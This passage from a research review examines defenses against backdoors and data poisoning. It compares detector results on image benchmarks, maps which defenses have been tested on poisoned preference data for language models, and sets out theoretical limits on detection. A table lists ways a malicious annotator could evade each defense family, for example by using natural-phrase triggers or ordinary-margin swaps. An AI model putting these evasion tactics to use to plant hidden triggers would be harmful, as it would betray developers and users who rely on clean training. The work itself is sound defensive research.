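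| Defense | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 89.2 |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 55.6 | 81.1 | 9.7 | 89.2 |
| Activation clustering | 66.3 | 83.2 | 59.5 | 88.8 |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 80.8 |
| Frequency analysis | 9.9 | 28.5 | 61.2 | 73.9 |
| Low-loss removal | 81.3 | 63.9 | 45.5 | 86.2 |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.5 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 81.7 |
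| BaDLoss (their own) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 32.7 | 10.3 |

*Neural Cleanse* had the best result against single attacks on traffic signs but no effect when every attack was present. Its figures were then identical to those without a defense, presumably because the small masks lowered the median. An attack success rate means little without the classifier's accuracy. Judged by that rate alone, frequency analysis seems to do well on CIFAR-10, but it discarded so much data that the retrained classifier's accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

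The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. They ran with default settings, and the low-loss method is a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning that deletes 15% of the data. Alex and colleagues dropped the original unlearning step because it was unstable in their tests. The abstract's average for "other defenses", 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on GTSRB, appears to include the row with no defense. The six defenses alone average 61.7% and 83.5%, which is still a failure, and several did badly even against single attacks. On CIFAR-10, a four-pixel patch carried by 1% of the images still succeeded 88.6% of the time after the spectral signatures defense.

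Attacks can also make each other more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time in the mixture. Alex and colleagues suspect that a patch attack in the same corner made the network more sensitive to that area.

BaDLoss records the loss of every image over 30 epochs and compares it with the losses of 250 trusted images. It removes the 40% of images whose loss curves lie furthest from the trusted ones, whether the model learned them unusually fast or slowly. This suits preference data better than a filter that removes only one extreme, because poisoned pairs can have high or low losses depending on how the attacker chose them. But removing 40% would discard about 17,000 pairs of the "harmless" split, and Alex and colleagues concede that an informed attacker could choose triggers and poisoning rates that imitate clean loss curves. There seems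 to be no trial of BaDLoss on preference pairs, nor of several preference backdoors planted at once by different annotators.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table below shows which defense families researchers have tried on language models with poisoned preference data. The first three columns cover backdoors with a trigger. "Tested" means that someone ran such a method, whatever the result, and "none known" means that no published test is known.

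| Family | Reward model | Policy from reinforcement learning | Policy from DPO | Poison without a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in embeddings or gradients | none known | none known | tested | tested |
| Loss or margin filters | none known | none known | tested | tested |
| Prompt filters and altered prompts | none known | tested | tested | no trigger to find |
| Trigger reconstruction | none known | tested | none known | no trigger to find |
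| Activation detectors | none known | tested | none known | none known |
| Removal without the trigger | none known | tested | tested | none known |

The comparison has no results for reward models, even though backdooring a reward model takes far less poisoned data than backdooring a policy. Models are available for testing, since Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned reward models as a benchmark. *SAFER* examines a reward model's activations, but its data contains no trigger.

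The four tests in the next column are less independent than they look because they all used some or all of the five policies from the trigger-finding competition. Defense coverage is also incomplete for language-model backdoors in general. Zhou and colleagues' table of attacks lists known defenses as "Nil" for several, including MEGen and PoisonPrompt.

### What theory rules out

More testing can't produce a detector that works against every backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Pichler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting examples. They give the detector generous help: it sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data. They then ask how many training examples $N$ there must be before any detector can keep its error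 probability below $\alpha$ against every possible attack. When the number of possible examples $|\mathcal X|$ is large, the answer is at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $\beta$ limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the bound is about 10 for a small table of flower measurements and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For prompts of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the same formula gives about $10^{43}$.

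An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws all the poison from a secretly chosen thousandth of them. Every poisoned example could have appeared honestly, so only repeated examples would reveal the attack, and in a space this large there are none. A swapped preference pair is a little like this, because an honest annotator could have made the same choice, but the comparison doesn't hold for "SUDO", which hardly ever occurs in clean prompts. When the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap at all, the bound no longer limits detection. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific cases, but conclude that a detector has to be built with particular attackers in mind.

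Results are more encouraging for a defender who has a specific input to judge. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function that gives the trigger a different label but disagrees with the first on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
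4. The defender receives either the first function with a random input or the second with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible combination, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender wins by relearning the function from a small random sample. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the relearned function predicts the honest label. If several such predictions disagree with the label given by the function being checked, the input is probably the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai used much the same idea when they trained substitute models on ordinary prompts. This defense is easier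 when the trigger is rarer, unlike data screening, which becomes harder as poisoned examples become rarer.

For the guarantee to apply to a large network, $\varepsilon$ would have to be tiny, because the network's VC dimension is enormous. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense covers all circuits of moderate size. Unlike someone poisoning preference data, the attacker in their game can rewrite the function freely but can't choose the trigger.

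*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. In this construction, even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell the backdoored weights from honest ones. An annotator controls neither the random numbers nor the weights, so these proofs matter more to someone auditing another party's model than to a developer checking purchased preference data.

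### What each family assumes instead

Every detector must rely on assumptions, so a fair way to compare the families is by the assumptions each one relies on and how an attacker could violate them.

| Family | Assumption | How an annotator might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in embeddings or gradients | poisoned pairs lie apart from clean ones | keep the honest label on some triggered pairs |
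| Loss or margin filters | poisoned pairs are unusually hard or easy to fit | swap pairs with ordinary margins |
| Prompt filters and altered prompts | the trigger is odd text, or affects other requests too | use a natural phrase, or a behavior unrelated to refusals |
| Trigger reconstruction | no honest phrase changes behavior as strongly | use a weaker trigger |
| Activation detectors | a trigger produces activations that normal prompts don't | use a phrase that is common in normal prompts |
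| Removal without the trigger | the defender can describe the unwanted behavior, or the backdoor has its own neurons | plant an unexpected behavior |

Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption that attackers have a reason not to break. They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output on similar examples, and they assume that the trigger is stronger than any other equally common feature. If the assumption is false, some natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own. To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 classifiers for each set-up on random subsets of CIFAR-10, which would take too much compute with language models.

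Even so, the assumption failed in one of the eight set-ups, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the data already contained enough poisoned images to teach the model the trigger completely, so adding another changed nothing and the trigger looked weak. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC of the estimated strengths from 0.609 to 0.993. In preference data, a common instruction such as "briefly" could well be stronger than the trigger, and this method would then flag unpoisoned pairs first.

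Another approach makes an assumption only about the clean data. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the result. Khaddaj and colleagues note that protecting against more than a few poisoned examples this way reduces accuracy. If 212 poisoned pairs each fell in a different part, the developer would need at least 425 parts to guarantee a majority of clean models. Each part of the "harmless" split would then have about 100 pairs, far too few to train a useful reward model.
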